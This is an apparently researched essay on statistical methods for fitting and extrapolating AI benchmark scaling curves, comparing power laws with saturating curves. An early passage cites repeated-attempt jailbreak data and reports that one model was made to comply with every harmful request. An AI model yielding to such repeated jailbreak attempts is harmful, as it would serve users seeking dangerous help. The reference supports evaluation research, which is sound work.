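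The power law was puzzling, because the failure rate on each problem ought to fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted each problem separately. They used Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and another team's data on jailbreaking, in which attackers repeatedly try to get a model to comply with each of 159 harmful requests. In both sets, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law.

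Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the spread of difficulty accounts for this. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies such a tail of very hard problems. An exception in the jailbreaking data supports the explanation. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the model for which attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries. It had no tail of nearly impossible requests, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law.

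The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions. Removing the hardest questions from a benchmark could turn a power law into something close to an exponential, even if the model stayed the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used the result for prediction. They estimated the distribution of p and calculated the curve from it, rather than fitting a line to the average on log-log axes. In simulations with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line. They estimate that fitting a line would take 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to be as accurate.

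The most informative problems produce the least data. After 100 tries, a problem with p at 0.1% will usually look the same as one with p at 0.001%, because neither has produced a success. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues uses the number of problems with no successes and relies on an assumed distribution to estimate how p varies among them.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated only the slope of the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) later showed how to predict coverage at larger k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* compared a single Beta distribution with mixtures of several, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The criterion chose the single Beta in 95% of the fits to repeated tasks. This is encouraging for the single-Beta model, but a handful of tries per task could easily miss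 a second cluster of very hard tasks.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows why adding problems doesn't solve this. With n tries per problem, the results determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, however many problems the benchmark contains. Coverage at k tries depends on the averages up to p^k, so the results can't determine it when k is above n. Suppose a model gets one try per problem and solves 1% of them. If it would always solve those problems and never solve the others, coverage stays at 1% however many tries it gets. If every problem instead has a 1% chance of being solved on each try, coverage reaches 99.996% after 1,000 tries. A fitted Beta distribution gives an estimate between these extremes, but where it falls depends on the distribution's assumed shape.

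### The power law of practice

Psychologists had a similar debate about human learning. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that the time people need for a task falls as a power of the amount they have practised. This became known as the power law of practice.

Averaging over people can produce a power law even when no individual follows one. If each person improves exponentially but at a different rate, fast learners account for most of the early gains in the average and slow learners for most of the late ones. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of vestibular (balance) memory, credits Anderson and Tweney, among others, with pointing out the same effect in forgetting. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) later proved mathematically that averaging can generate power functions.

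Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort tested the law of practice on individuals in 2000. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that they reanalysed 40 data sets from 24 skill-learning experiments, with 475 participants in all. They compared a power function with an exponential on each participant's own data, and the exponential described the data better in more than 80% of cases. Averaging across participants biased the comparison towards the power function.

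The balance study found the same pattern in its own measurements. For individuals, the power function's typical error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. When the researchers fitted a single curve to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible, so the pooled fit alone gave no reason to prefer the exponential.

Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, object that both the power law and the exponential assume that improvement slows steadily from the start, which is sometimes clearly wrong. They compared the functions using methods that account for averaging and for some functions being more flexible than others. In a clear majority of the experimental designs, the results favoured a *delayed* exponential. Averaging exponentials can't produce a delay, so something must change within the learner.

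Forgetting is more contested, and in some data a power function also describes individual people better. One possible explanation, proposed by Sikström and mentioned in the balance study, is that a single memory may depend on several traces that fade exponentially at different rates. An individual's curve would then already be an average. The curve for a long AI task with several parts could also be an average.

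A power law in the average score on an AI benchmark doesn't establish that the system improves by a power law on any individual task. Evaluators should therefore look at the number of successes on each task before fitting a curve to the average.

### A plateau with a chosen cut-off

All the averages so far reach 100% eventually. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, allow for a lower ceiling:

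F(N) = F_max·(1 − (1 − p)^N).

Here N is the number of answers per problem and F_max is the ceiling. The formula is used both for independent answers and for a model that revises one answer over multiple rounds. For revision, p is the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer, and the formula assumes a right answer stays right.

One more answer adds F_max·p·(1 − p)^N to the expected score. Wang and colleagues say that the plateau begins when this gain drops below a threshold ε, which the user chooses. Solving for N gives the cut-off

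N* = ln(ε/(F_max·p)) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose F_max is 90% and p is 10%. If the user wants at least one percentage point from each extra answer, the cut-off is 21. If a tenth of a point is enough, it is 43. The half-saturation point is about 7 in both cases.

N* is thus a rule for when to stop adding answers, and the score at N* may still be well below its ceiling, F_max. In the first example, the score is 80% after 21 answers, ten points below F_max. The shortfall at N* is about ε/p, so it is larger when successes are rarer.

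Wang and colleagues tested the formula on two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and up to 32 answers per problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the predicted and observed plateaus for independent answers had correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because Wang and colleagues estimated p for every problem, including the test problems, from up to 32 answers to that same problem. The formula's predictions therefore already drew on the outcomes they were supposed to predict. For revision, the appendix as printed estimates p as the round of the first success divided by 32, which gives a higher p to problems that took longer to solve. The standard estimate would be one divided by that round.

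Fitting a single p to a whole benchmark can also create a false ceiling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that p may vary between problems and that F_max is hard to determine. Suppose the true average after k tries is k/(k + 10), which rises toward 100%. It is 62% after 16 tries and 76% after 32. A saturating exponential through those two points levels off at 81%. At 8 tries, it is also within about three points of the true curve, so the fit would look reasonable.

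### Where a ceiling comes from

Even a correct estimate of F_max doesn't show why the score levels off. The score may have reached the top of the scale, some questions may be faulty, correct answers may go unrecognised, the system may be unable to solve some tasks, or the method may have reached its limit. Only the last two are limits on capability.

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.44% coverage on a sample of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, after 10,000 tries. More tries could add at most 1.56 points, but that limit doesn't show how the model would do on harder problems. Here a forecaster can set the ceiling at 100% without estimating it, but needs a harder test to forecast further progress.

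Faulty questions can lower the highest score a model can reach. Brown and colleagues sampled 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found that one had a wrong answer in the key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 tries, so it could score no more than 127 out of 128, or 99.2%. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version sometimes gave it, and so scored higher on this question.

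Other faults mainly slow the rise. Brown and colleagues were able to check the tests for 122 problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For 35 of them, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Some of those tests accept only one of several valid outputs. A model can still pass by happening to produce that output, so the fault reduces p but not to zero. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same solution. With many tries, this can also inflate the score, because some solutions pass only on a lucky run. Coverage was similar when Brown and colleagues removed those problems. A forecaster can estimate this kind of ceiling by checking the questions, and should expect it to move when someone corrects them.

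A system may produce the right answer without being able to pick it out. On the MATH sample, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tested automatic methods for choosing one answer from each set of tries, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

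Majority voting levels off early because the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of tries grows. If that answer is wrong, more tries make the vote more likely to pick it. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, and for these models it had almost reached that limit after about 100 tries.

This ceiling disappears when there is a reliable way to check answers, such as software that verifies formal proofs. Without one, a forecaster should extrapolate the score after selection, because coverage may include correct answers that nobody could have identified as correct.

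Guessing can also raise coverage. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested by Wang and colleagues reached coverage of 72% with 4 answers, 85% with 8 and 96.5% with 32. Pure guessing would give 68%, 90% and 99.99%. The model's accuracy after majority voting stayed between 39% and 40% throughout. Guessing would explain most of the steep rise in coverage, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that GPQA benefits from exploring diverse solutions.

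Guessing was less of a problem on GSM8K, where answers are numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to the expected answer and judged more than 90% valid. On problems the model solved in at most a tenth of its tries, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the four invalid chains came from the question with the wrong answer key.

A system may have no chance of solving some tasks. If those tasks make up a share q of the total and its chances per try on the rest follow Beta(1, b), its average success rate after k tries is (1 − q)·k/(k + b), a hyperbola with a ceiling of 1 − q. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries, so more tries were evidently not a practical way to improve their results. Llama and Gemma models solved some, and Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training had included less code.

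No finite number of failures can show that p is exactly zero. After 10,000 failures on one problem, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve every problem given unlimited tries. "Unsolvable" therefore means unsolvable within any budget someone would pay for. A forecaster can expect extra tries to achieve little on such problems, but the next model may not have the same ceiling.

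Finally, a method can stop producing gains before the model reaches the limit of what it can solve. The 7-billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues had found the correct answer at some point on 60% of the AIME 2025 problems after four rounds of revision, and the figure was still 60% after 32 rounds. When the same model wrote 32 independent answers instead, at least one was correct on 70% of the problems. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems, but the model could clearly solve those three. Wang and colleagues suggest that revision can carry errors forward or get stuck near a poor answer.

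A limit like this holds for any number of further rounds of the same procedure, and a curve fitted to the rounds could estimate it correctly. But it would not apply to a developer who can switch to generating independent answers.

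## Why a short measured range cannot separate the curves

Suppose an AI system's score follows a Michaelis–Menten hyperbola that starts at 0, has a ceiling A of 65%, and reaches half that ceiling at K = 100 units of input. Its developers have tested it only at inputs from 5 to 50, or K/20 to K/2. They don't know the true curve, so they try a pure power law. With x as the input, 0.83·x^0.845 stays within about 4% of the true score over that range.

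As the input grows tenfold from 5 to 50, the score grows sevenfold from 3.1% to 21.7%, so a power law through both ends has an exponent of log₁₀ 7, or about 0.845. On log-log axes, the hyperbola's slope is K/(K + x), which falls from 0.95 at an input of 5 to 0.67 at 50. The curve therefore rises above the straight line joining its ends, by at most about 8% of the line's value. Raising the whole line by 4% reduces the largest error to about 4%, which occurs near the middle and at both ends.

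| Input | True score (%) | Power law (%) | Standard error with 500 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 40.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 59.1 | 284 | 2.2 |

The last column is the typical chance error in a score from a 500-question test, √(s(1 − s)/500) for a true success rate s. Within the measured range, the power law is off by at most about half this error. At ten times K, the true score is 0.91 of the ceiling, but the power law gives 4.4 times the ceiling.

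The power law passes 65% at an input of 175 and 100% at an input of 291. Its forecast for four or five times the largest measured input would therefore be far too high but still look possible, unlike a forecast of 284%.

### The same curve near its midpoint

Suppose the developers test the same system from K/3 to 3K (33 to 300 units). The score climbs from 25% to 75% of its ceiling. On a semi-log plot, the straight line joining the two ends differs from the hyperbola by at most 0.9% of the ceiling, or 0.6 points. That is smaller than the standard error of a 500-question test, which is between 1.7 and 2.2 points over this range, so the developers would probably report log-linear scaling.

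This mistake leads to smaller errors than the first one, because the log-linear curve's error grows much more slowly with the input than the power law's. The line reaches the ceiling at exactly 9K. At 10K it gives 67% where the true score is 59%, and at 100K it gives 101% where the true score is 64%.

### The ridge between ceiling and half-saturation point

Even among curves with a ceiling, one with the wrong ceiling can fit just as well as the right one. Far below the half-saturation point K, a Hill curve that starts at 0 and has ceiling A is close to the power law (A/K^h)·x^h, so A and K matter only through the ratio A/K^h. With h at 1, a ceiling of 65 with K at 100 and a ceiling of 130 with K at 200 give nearly the same scores at small inputs. K has a separate effect only through the bend in the curve. When h is 1, the curve is 5% below its initial straight line at a twentieth of K and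 a third below it at half of K. To estimate the ceiling, the developers have to measure that shortfall accurately from scores that have chance errors of 8% to 25%.

The next table covers inputs of 5 to 50 again. For each assumed ceiling, it uses the K that best fits the true scores, giving more weight to scores with smaller standard errors.

| Ceiling (%) | Best K | Score at 5 | Score at 10 | Score at 20 | Score at 50 | Forecast for 1,000 |
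|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 38 |
| 65 (true) | 100 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 21.7 | 59 |
| 100 | 171 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 85 |

The curve with a ceiling of 100 stays within one point of the true value at every measured input. The curve with a ceiling of 40 is off by 2.1 points at an input of 50, slightly more than one standard error. At an input of 1,000, however, the forecast is 85% for the first curve and 38% for the second. The ceiling grows two and a half times down the table, while the ratio A/K falls only from 0.77 to 0.58.

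If we map how well each pair of A and K values fits the data, with A on one axis and K on the other, the good fits form a long, narrow ridge. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) drew such maps in *Sigmoids behaving badly* for a slightly noisy logistic curve over time. They plotted the error, so the ridge appears as a trench. With early data, a vast area of the map fitted equally well. As more data arrived, this area narrowed to the trench, and only much later to a single point.

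Leaving the steepness h free makes the ridge longer. If A and K grow together while h stays at about 0.82, the Hill curve becomes a power law over the measured range, so the power law lies at the far end of the ridge. Scores around the midpoint don't fully separate the curves either. A Hill curve with a ceiling of 100, K at 300 and h at 0.72 stays within 1.4 points of the true hyperbola from 33 to 300 units, and gives 70% at 1,000 units.

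### What the ridge does to a confidence interval

A profile likelihood shows how far the ridge extends. The analyst fixes the ceiling at one value, refits all the other parameters, records how much worse the fit becomes, and repeats this for other ceilings. The usual measure is the deviance, which is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit. When errors are roughly normal, the deviance is the increase in the sum of squared residuals, with each residual measured in standard errors. The 95% confidence interval contains the ceilings with a deviance below 3.84. Maiwald, Hass and colleagues (2016), in *Driving the Model to Its Limit*, call a parameter practically non-identifiable if its profile has a lowest point but stays under the threshold on at least one side, which leaves the interval with no end on that side.

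Suppose the developers run four tests, at inputs of 5, 10, 20 and 50, each with its own 500 questions, and the scores land exactly on the true hyperbola. If they know h is 1, the deviance is 6.0 for a ceiling of 30%, 1.8 for 40% and 0.6 for 100%. The 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 34% to more than 1,000%, so it includes every possible ceiling above 34%. A straight line, which is a hyperbola with an infinite ceiling, has a deviance of 4.3 and falls just outside the interval. With ordinary chance errors in the scores, it would often fall inside, and the interval would have no upper end.

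If the developers also have to estimate h, an infinite ceiling raises the deviance by only about 0.2. Deviance grows in proportion to the number of questions, so ruling out the power law would take roughly 8,000 questions at each of the four inputs.

Standard fitting software usually calculates an interval from how sharply the fit worsens right next to the best estimate, assuming that it keeps worsening in the same way further out. For the four tests with h known, this gives a ceiling of 65 ± 58, an interval from 7% to 123%. The lower end is wrong, since the system has already scored 21.7%. The upper end is too low, because the fit worsens much more slowly towards high ceilings than towards low ones. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, intervals calculated this way are always finite, so they can't show that a parameter has no upper bound.

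R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve explains, is even less help. It compares the curve's errors with the total spread of the scores, and any curve that rises at about the right rate accounts for most of that spread. On the four scores in the example, R² is 0.995 for the power law, 0.994 for the hyperbola with a ceiling of 100 and 0.976 for the hyperbola with a ceiling of 40. But for an input of 1,000, the three curves forecast 284%, 85% and 38% respectively.

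Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested R² on pharmacological and biochemical data simulated from known formulas. They compared it with Akaike weights, which measure relative support and penalise extra parameters. In some cases the true formula had up to 500 times the support of a rival, but the two R² values differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. R² may therefore be nearly the same for two curves even when the data can separate them.

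### Enzymes at low concentrations

Enzyme chemists have the same difficulty with the original Michaelis–Menten curve. They write V for the maximum reaction rate and K_M for the half-saturation point. The substrate is the substance that the enzyme converts.

Schnell (2026), in *From Signals to Measurands*, simulated two experiments with the same enzyme, the same noise and a K_M of 50 micromolar. Both follow the substrate as the enzyme uses it up. The first starts at 10 micromolar, a fifth of K_M, and has 50 readings, all below K_M. The second starts at 200 micromolar, four times K_M, and has 60 readings as the concentration falls past K_M. The formula fits both sets of readings well, with errors about as large as the noise would produce.

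Only the second experiment measures K_M, with a 95% profile interval of 48.4 to 50.5 micromolar. In the first, the deviance levels off at 1.68, below the threshold of 3.84, as K_M grows towards infinity, so the interval has no upper end. Schnell then repeated each simulation 400 times. The central 95% of the K_M estimates ran from 48.6 to 51.3 in the second experiment, and from about 15 to the search limit of 10,000 in the first.

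Extra readings hardly helped. Schnell gave the first design four times as many readings over the same period, and then six times as many over a period five times as long. The plausible values of K_M still spanned a factor of 100 to 1,000, and in most repetitions they reached the upper limit of the search. Repeating the same measurements can in principle make such a parameter identifiable, as Maiwald and colleagues note, but chance errors shrink only with the square root of the number of readings, and the bend in the curve is tiny far below K_M.

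Both of Schnell's designs did determine the ratio V/K_M, which corresponds to A/K. One fitting run on the first design stopped about 0.05% short of the best fit. Its K_M differed from the best estimate by 13%, but its V/K_M differed by less than 2%. If a forecaster's estimated ceiling changes noticeably when the fitting program starts from a different guess, the forecaster may have the same problem.

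Choi, Rempala and Kim (2017), in *Beyond the Michaelis-Menten equation*, found the ridge with Bayesian methods, which return many plausible pairs of maximum rate and K_M instead of one best pair. They used simulated reactions, so they knew the true values. When the substrate was scarce relative to K_M, the plausible pairs lay along a line on which a higher maximum rate came with a higher K_M. When the substrate was plentiful, the pairs had nearly the same maximum rate, but K_M could take almost any value because the enzyme was working near full speed throughout.

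*Diverse Data Sets Can Yield Reliable Information through Mechanistic Modeling*, a study of how the body clears salicylic acid, reports that data from below roughly a tenth of K_M or above roughly ten times K_M are nearly useless for estimating K_M. Fits to low or high concentrations alone gave poorly determined values, but a joint fit to low, middle and high concentrations gave good ones.

These limits are hard to apply because one has to know K_M roughly before choosing concentrations that will reveal it, a problem Choi and colleagues call a conundrum. They also say that the standard method, which measures initial reaction rates, generally needs concentrations above ten times K_M, which chemists often can't reach. An AI developer who has used the whole compute budget likewise can't take measurements at higher levels of compute.

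*Role of the Substrate Specificity-Defining Residues of Human SIRT5*, a study of a human enzyme, lists K_M and the maximum rate per enzyme molecule as "ND" for one reaction because the researchers couldn't use a high enough substrate concentration. For that reaction, it reports only their ratio.

### How uncertain a logistic ceiling is

Forecasters have fitted logistic curves to the growth of sales and technologies over time for decades. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits that Modis and Alain Debecker made to simulated data, varying the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling has an uncertainty below 20% at 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis,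 2007) gives the same 20% at 95% confidence, so the rule is only approximate.

A Hill curve is a logistic in ln x, so the rule should apply roughly to AI scores at inputs spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis. Even when the data reach K and the logistic formula is correct, the estimate of a true 65% ceiling can be off by 20% either way, which means 52% to 78%. The four tests in the worked example stop at half of K, and their chance errors are mostly larger than 10%.

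The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis writes that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He tries to compensate by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is true, but a margin that wide would make many forecasts useless for planning.

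Sandberg and colleagues find the same bias in logistic fits to early data, which tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They explain that early data contain little information about the ceiling because a logistic curve grows at the rate k·y·(1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with L, the factor in brackets is close to 1 whatever L is, so k can be estimated from the data but almost nothing can be learned about L.

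S-curves with different ceilings can follow exactly the same path until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it. Even unlimited, noise-free measurements before that point couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 2 from a ceiling of 5. A logistic fit to the same data would return a definite ceiling, but only because the analyst chose the logistic formula.

One simulation is only weak evidence that early data can reveal a curve's ceiling. It took five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when the true growth rate was supplied. But the method assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range whose average is 1, so the estimates would have been near 1 even if the five points had contained no information about the ceiling.

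### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemic forecasts can be checked against data that arrived later. Cumulative infections often follow an S-curve, with its midpoint, or turning point, on the day new cases peak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect the turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. For the second wave, which reached its turning point on 24 May, data up to 25 May gave an estimated final total of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. By 6 June the estimate had settled at 249, just above that interval. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, likewise found that the projected final size converged only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

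Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked in *Predictability* whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave. Their model lets uninfected people move into and out of confinement. If confinement is strong enough, infections peak and decline. Otherwise, their growth slows and then settles into a slower exponential rise, until the virus begins to run out of people to infect. The curve of active cases bends in both situations, so the bend alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

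The model, fitted to Spain's daily COVID-19 counts from 1 to 29 March 2020, matched the past data well. The data ended about two weeks after the lockdown of 14 March. The plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and only 26% of them included a peak caused by confinement. The real peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its restrictions on 30 March, which the model had no way to include, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was a bad forecast.

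Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues used their own model to simulate an epidemic that confinement was too weak to stop, then fitted the model to complete, error-free case counts from the growth phase. The forecasts still diverged, and 3% of them wrongly showed the epidemic under control. Adding days of data did not steadily narrow the range of forecasts. Even with data up to three weeks after Spain's real peak, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

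Castro and colleagues also criticise the use of logistic and Gompertz curves for such forecasts, because these formulas can't describe growth that slows down without stopping. Similarly, fitting only saturating curves to AI scores whose growth has begun to slow will produce a ceiling, even if the scores will keep rising more slowly.

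## How to test one curve against another

A fair comparison of curves with and without a ceiling fits both kinds to the same scores, with the same assumptions about noise, and then checks how well each predicts scores left out of the fit.

### Starting with the noise

The standard errors given so far are binomial, so they cover only the chance variation from testing on a limited number of questions. Training runs that differ only in their random starting values also produce slightly different models. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, report that this variation can reach 3.5–4% of the loss. Adding test questions doesn't reduce it, so an analyst has to repeat some training runs to estimate its variance, then add that to the binomial variance.

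Errors at different inputs are often correlated. If every model takes the same test, an unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during one training run, share that run's good or bad luck. Suppose the correlation between checkpoints' errors is 0.9 for neighbours and falls geometrically with distance. A hundred checkpoints then estimate the average level about as precisely as five independent measurements, because n(1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) is 5.3 when n is 100. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval for that level about four times too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole training runs, or whole questions with their results at every input, and refit the curve each time.

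The next choice is whether to fit raw scores or their logarithms. Either way, each squared error should be weighted by one over its variance. In the earlier example of a hyperbola with a ceiling of 65% and K at 100, the score was 3.1% at an input of 5, with a standard error of 0.8 points, and 21.7% at an input of 50, with a standard error of 1.8 points. On the raw scale, the smaller score should therefore get 5.7 times the weight of the larger. On the logarithmic scale, the weights depend on the relative errors, which are 25% and 8.5%, so the larger score should get 8.7 times the weight of the smaller. Ordinary least squares weights the two scores equally, which gives the smaller one too little influence on the raw scale and too much on the logarithmic scale.

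In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data was very common. They advise against it because it exaggerates errors at small values. For benchmark scores, the analyst can avoid the problem by maximising the binomial likelihood directly.

Many papers on loss instead minimise the Huber loss of the logarithmic errors. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single bad run can't dominate the fit. This is a sensible way to estimate a curve, but the tests below need a likelihood, which requires specifying the size and distribution of the errors.

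### Making the power law a special case

With a starting score of 0, we can write the Hill curve as

gain = a·x^h / (1 + (a/A)·x^h), where a = A/K^h.

If the ceiling A grows without limit while a stays fixed, the second term in the denominator vanishes and leaves a·x^h. The pure power law is therefore the Hill curve with 1/A equal to 0. The meaning of 1/A is easier to see upside down:

1/gain = 1/A + 1/(a·x^h).

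As the input grows, the last term shrinks to nothing, and 1/A is what remains.

This makes 1/A a better quantity to report than A. The interval for the ceiling A often has no upper end, which is awkward to print and easy to leave out. On the 1/A scale, "no ceiling" is zero. When the developers in the example knew that h was 1, their 95% interval for the ceiling ran from 34% to more than 1,000%. With scores written as fractions, the interval for 1/A runs from just above 0 to 2.9, and a ceiling of 100% corresponds to 1/A = 1.

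The usual likelihood-ratio test rejects the simpler curve, here the power law, at the 5% level if its deviance exceeds 3.84. That threshold is correct only if the estimate can fall on either side of the value under test, which here is 1/A = 0. Fitting programs normally forbid a negative 1/A because it would send the gain to infinity at a finite input. If the power law is true, chance errors would push the best estimate below zero about half the time. The program then returns zero, and the deviance is exactly zero. The deviance follows the usual chi-squared distribution only in the other half of cases, so the correct 5% threshold is 2.71. An analyst who uses 3.84 is running a 2.5% test, which favours the power law.

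Both thresholds are approximations for large samples. With few or correlated scores, it is safer to simulate several hundred data sets from the fitted power law, fit both curves to each one, and count how often the deviance is at least as large as in the real data.

A rising power law has no upper limit, so it must fail before a percentage score reaches 100%, and rejecting it is not very informative. Failing to reject it is more informative, because it means there is no reliable sign in the scores of the bend needed to estimate a ceiling.

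A second family covers the power law, the log-linear curve and the power law with a ceiling in one formula:

score = c + b·(x^λ − 1)/λ.

When λ is positive, this curve is a constant plus a power of the input, with no ceiling. As λ approaches 0, it becomes c + b·ln x. When λ is negative, it is a power law with a ceiling of c + b/|λ|. The three curves in the opening comparison, which all passed through 20 and 40 points, have λ values of 0.30, 0 and −0.18. Because λ can take either sign, the log-linear curve (λ = 0) isn't at the boundary of λ's range, so the ordinary threshold of 3.84 applies. If the interval for λ includes both signs, you can't tell from the scores whether there is a ceiling.

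### Curvature in the residuals

A residual is the measured score minus the fitted one. If the curve has the right shape, residuals scatter around zero without a pattern. A power law fitted to saturating scores is too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle, so its residuals form an arch.

To test for the arch, the analyst can add a squared term to the straight line on log-log axes:

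ln(gain) = α + β·ln x + γ·(ln x)².

A negative γ means returns fall faster than they would under a power law. In the example, the log-log slope fell from 0.95 to 0.67 between inputs of 5 and 50, so γ is about −0.06. With 500 questions at each of the four inputs, the standard error of γ is roughly twice that size, so the test could not reliably distinguish this curve from a power law.

This curve is meant for diagnosis. With a negative γ it eventually peaks and falls, so it is unreliable far outside the data. It can still predict well over a modest distance. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a version for loss had an average error of 0.79% on held-out larger models, compared with 1.34% for a power law.

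A pattern in the residuals isn't enough to identify its cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, lists a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture and a fault in training as possible causes. An analyst who sees an arch should check whether the larger models were trained in the same way as the smaller ones before adding a ceiling to the formula.

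### AIC and BIC

Many pairs of curves are not nested. Neither the Weibull curve nor the Hill curve is a special case of the other, for instance. Analysts usually compare such curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2 ln L.

L is the likelihood of the observed scores under the best-fitting version of the curve, k is the number of fitted parameters, and n is the number of data points. Lower values are better. The difference in −2 ln L between two curves is the difference in their deviance.

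An extra parameter has to reduce −2 ln L by more than 2 to improve AIC, and by more than ln n to improve BIC. The right n is not always clear. Four tests with 500 questions each could count as 4 data points or 2,000, which makes the BIC penalty 1.4 or 7.6 per parameter. Correlated checkpoints are a bigger problem, because each one increases n and adds a term to the likelihood but provides little new information.

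The two criteria also require every curve to be fitted to the same quantity. If an analyst fits one curve to scores and another to their logarithms, the analyst must add 2·Σ ln(score) to the second curve's AIC before comparing the two values.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) avoids these problems when comparing a power law with an exponential in reasoning depth. Both curves have two parameters, and both fits use logarithms. The AIC favours the power law by at least 13.9 in all five settings. Since a difference of Δ corresponds to relative support of e^(Δ/2), a difference of 13.9 favours the power law by about a thousand to one. This is strong evidence against the exponential over the depths measured, but it does not distinguish the power law from a curve that follows it over those depths and bends later.

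If the four scores in the example land exactly on the true hyperbola, the best power law has a deviance of only 0.23. Both curves have two parameters, so their AICs also differ by 0.23, which gives the hyperbola only 1.12 times the support of the power law. AIC is working correctly, because it estimates how well each curve would predict new scores *at the same inputs*, and both would do about equally well. But at an input of 1,000, the hyperbola predicts a score of 59% and the power law predicts 256%.

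*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows how much the choice of best curve can depend on run length. It tracks how many rules a program finds in three toy domains. Across 213 short runs, a stretched exponential had the best AIC in 49%, a straight line in 22%, a power law in 16% and a log-normal curve in 13%. Under BIC, simpler curves won several of these runs instead. On five long runs of at least 200 epochs (passes of the procedure), a power law with an added saturation term won every time. That term was not identifiable on the short runs.

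### Predicting scores left out of the fit

The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the curve that fits the data best from the one that predicts best. Forecasters want the second, and they can test for it with held-out extrapolation. They fit each curve only to results at small inputs, then score its predictions against results already measured at larger inputs.

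Leaving out scores at random doesn't test how well a curve predicts beyond the data, because most of the missing points have neighbours on both sides and a flexible curve can fill them in. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports both kinds of check, leaving out one run at a time and predicting runs with twice as much compute as any in the fit. The second is harder, but it supports forecasts over another doubling of compute much better than forecasts over another thousandfold increase. Ideally, the held-out inputs should exceed the fitted inputs by at least the factor that the forecast has to cover.

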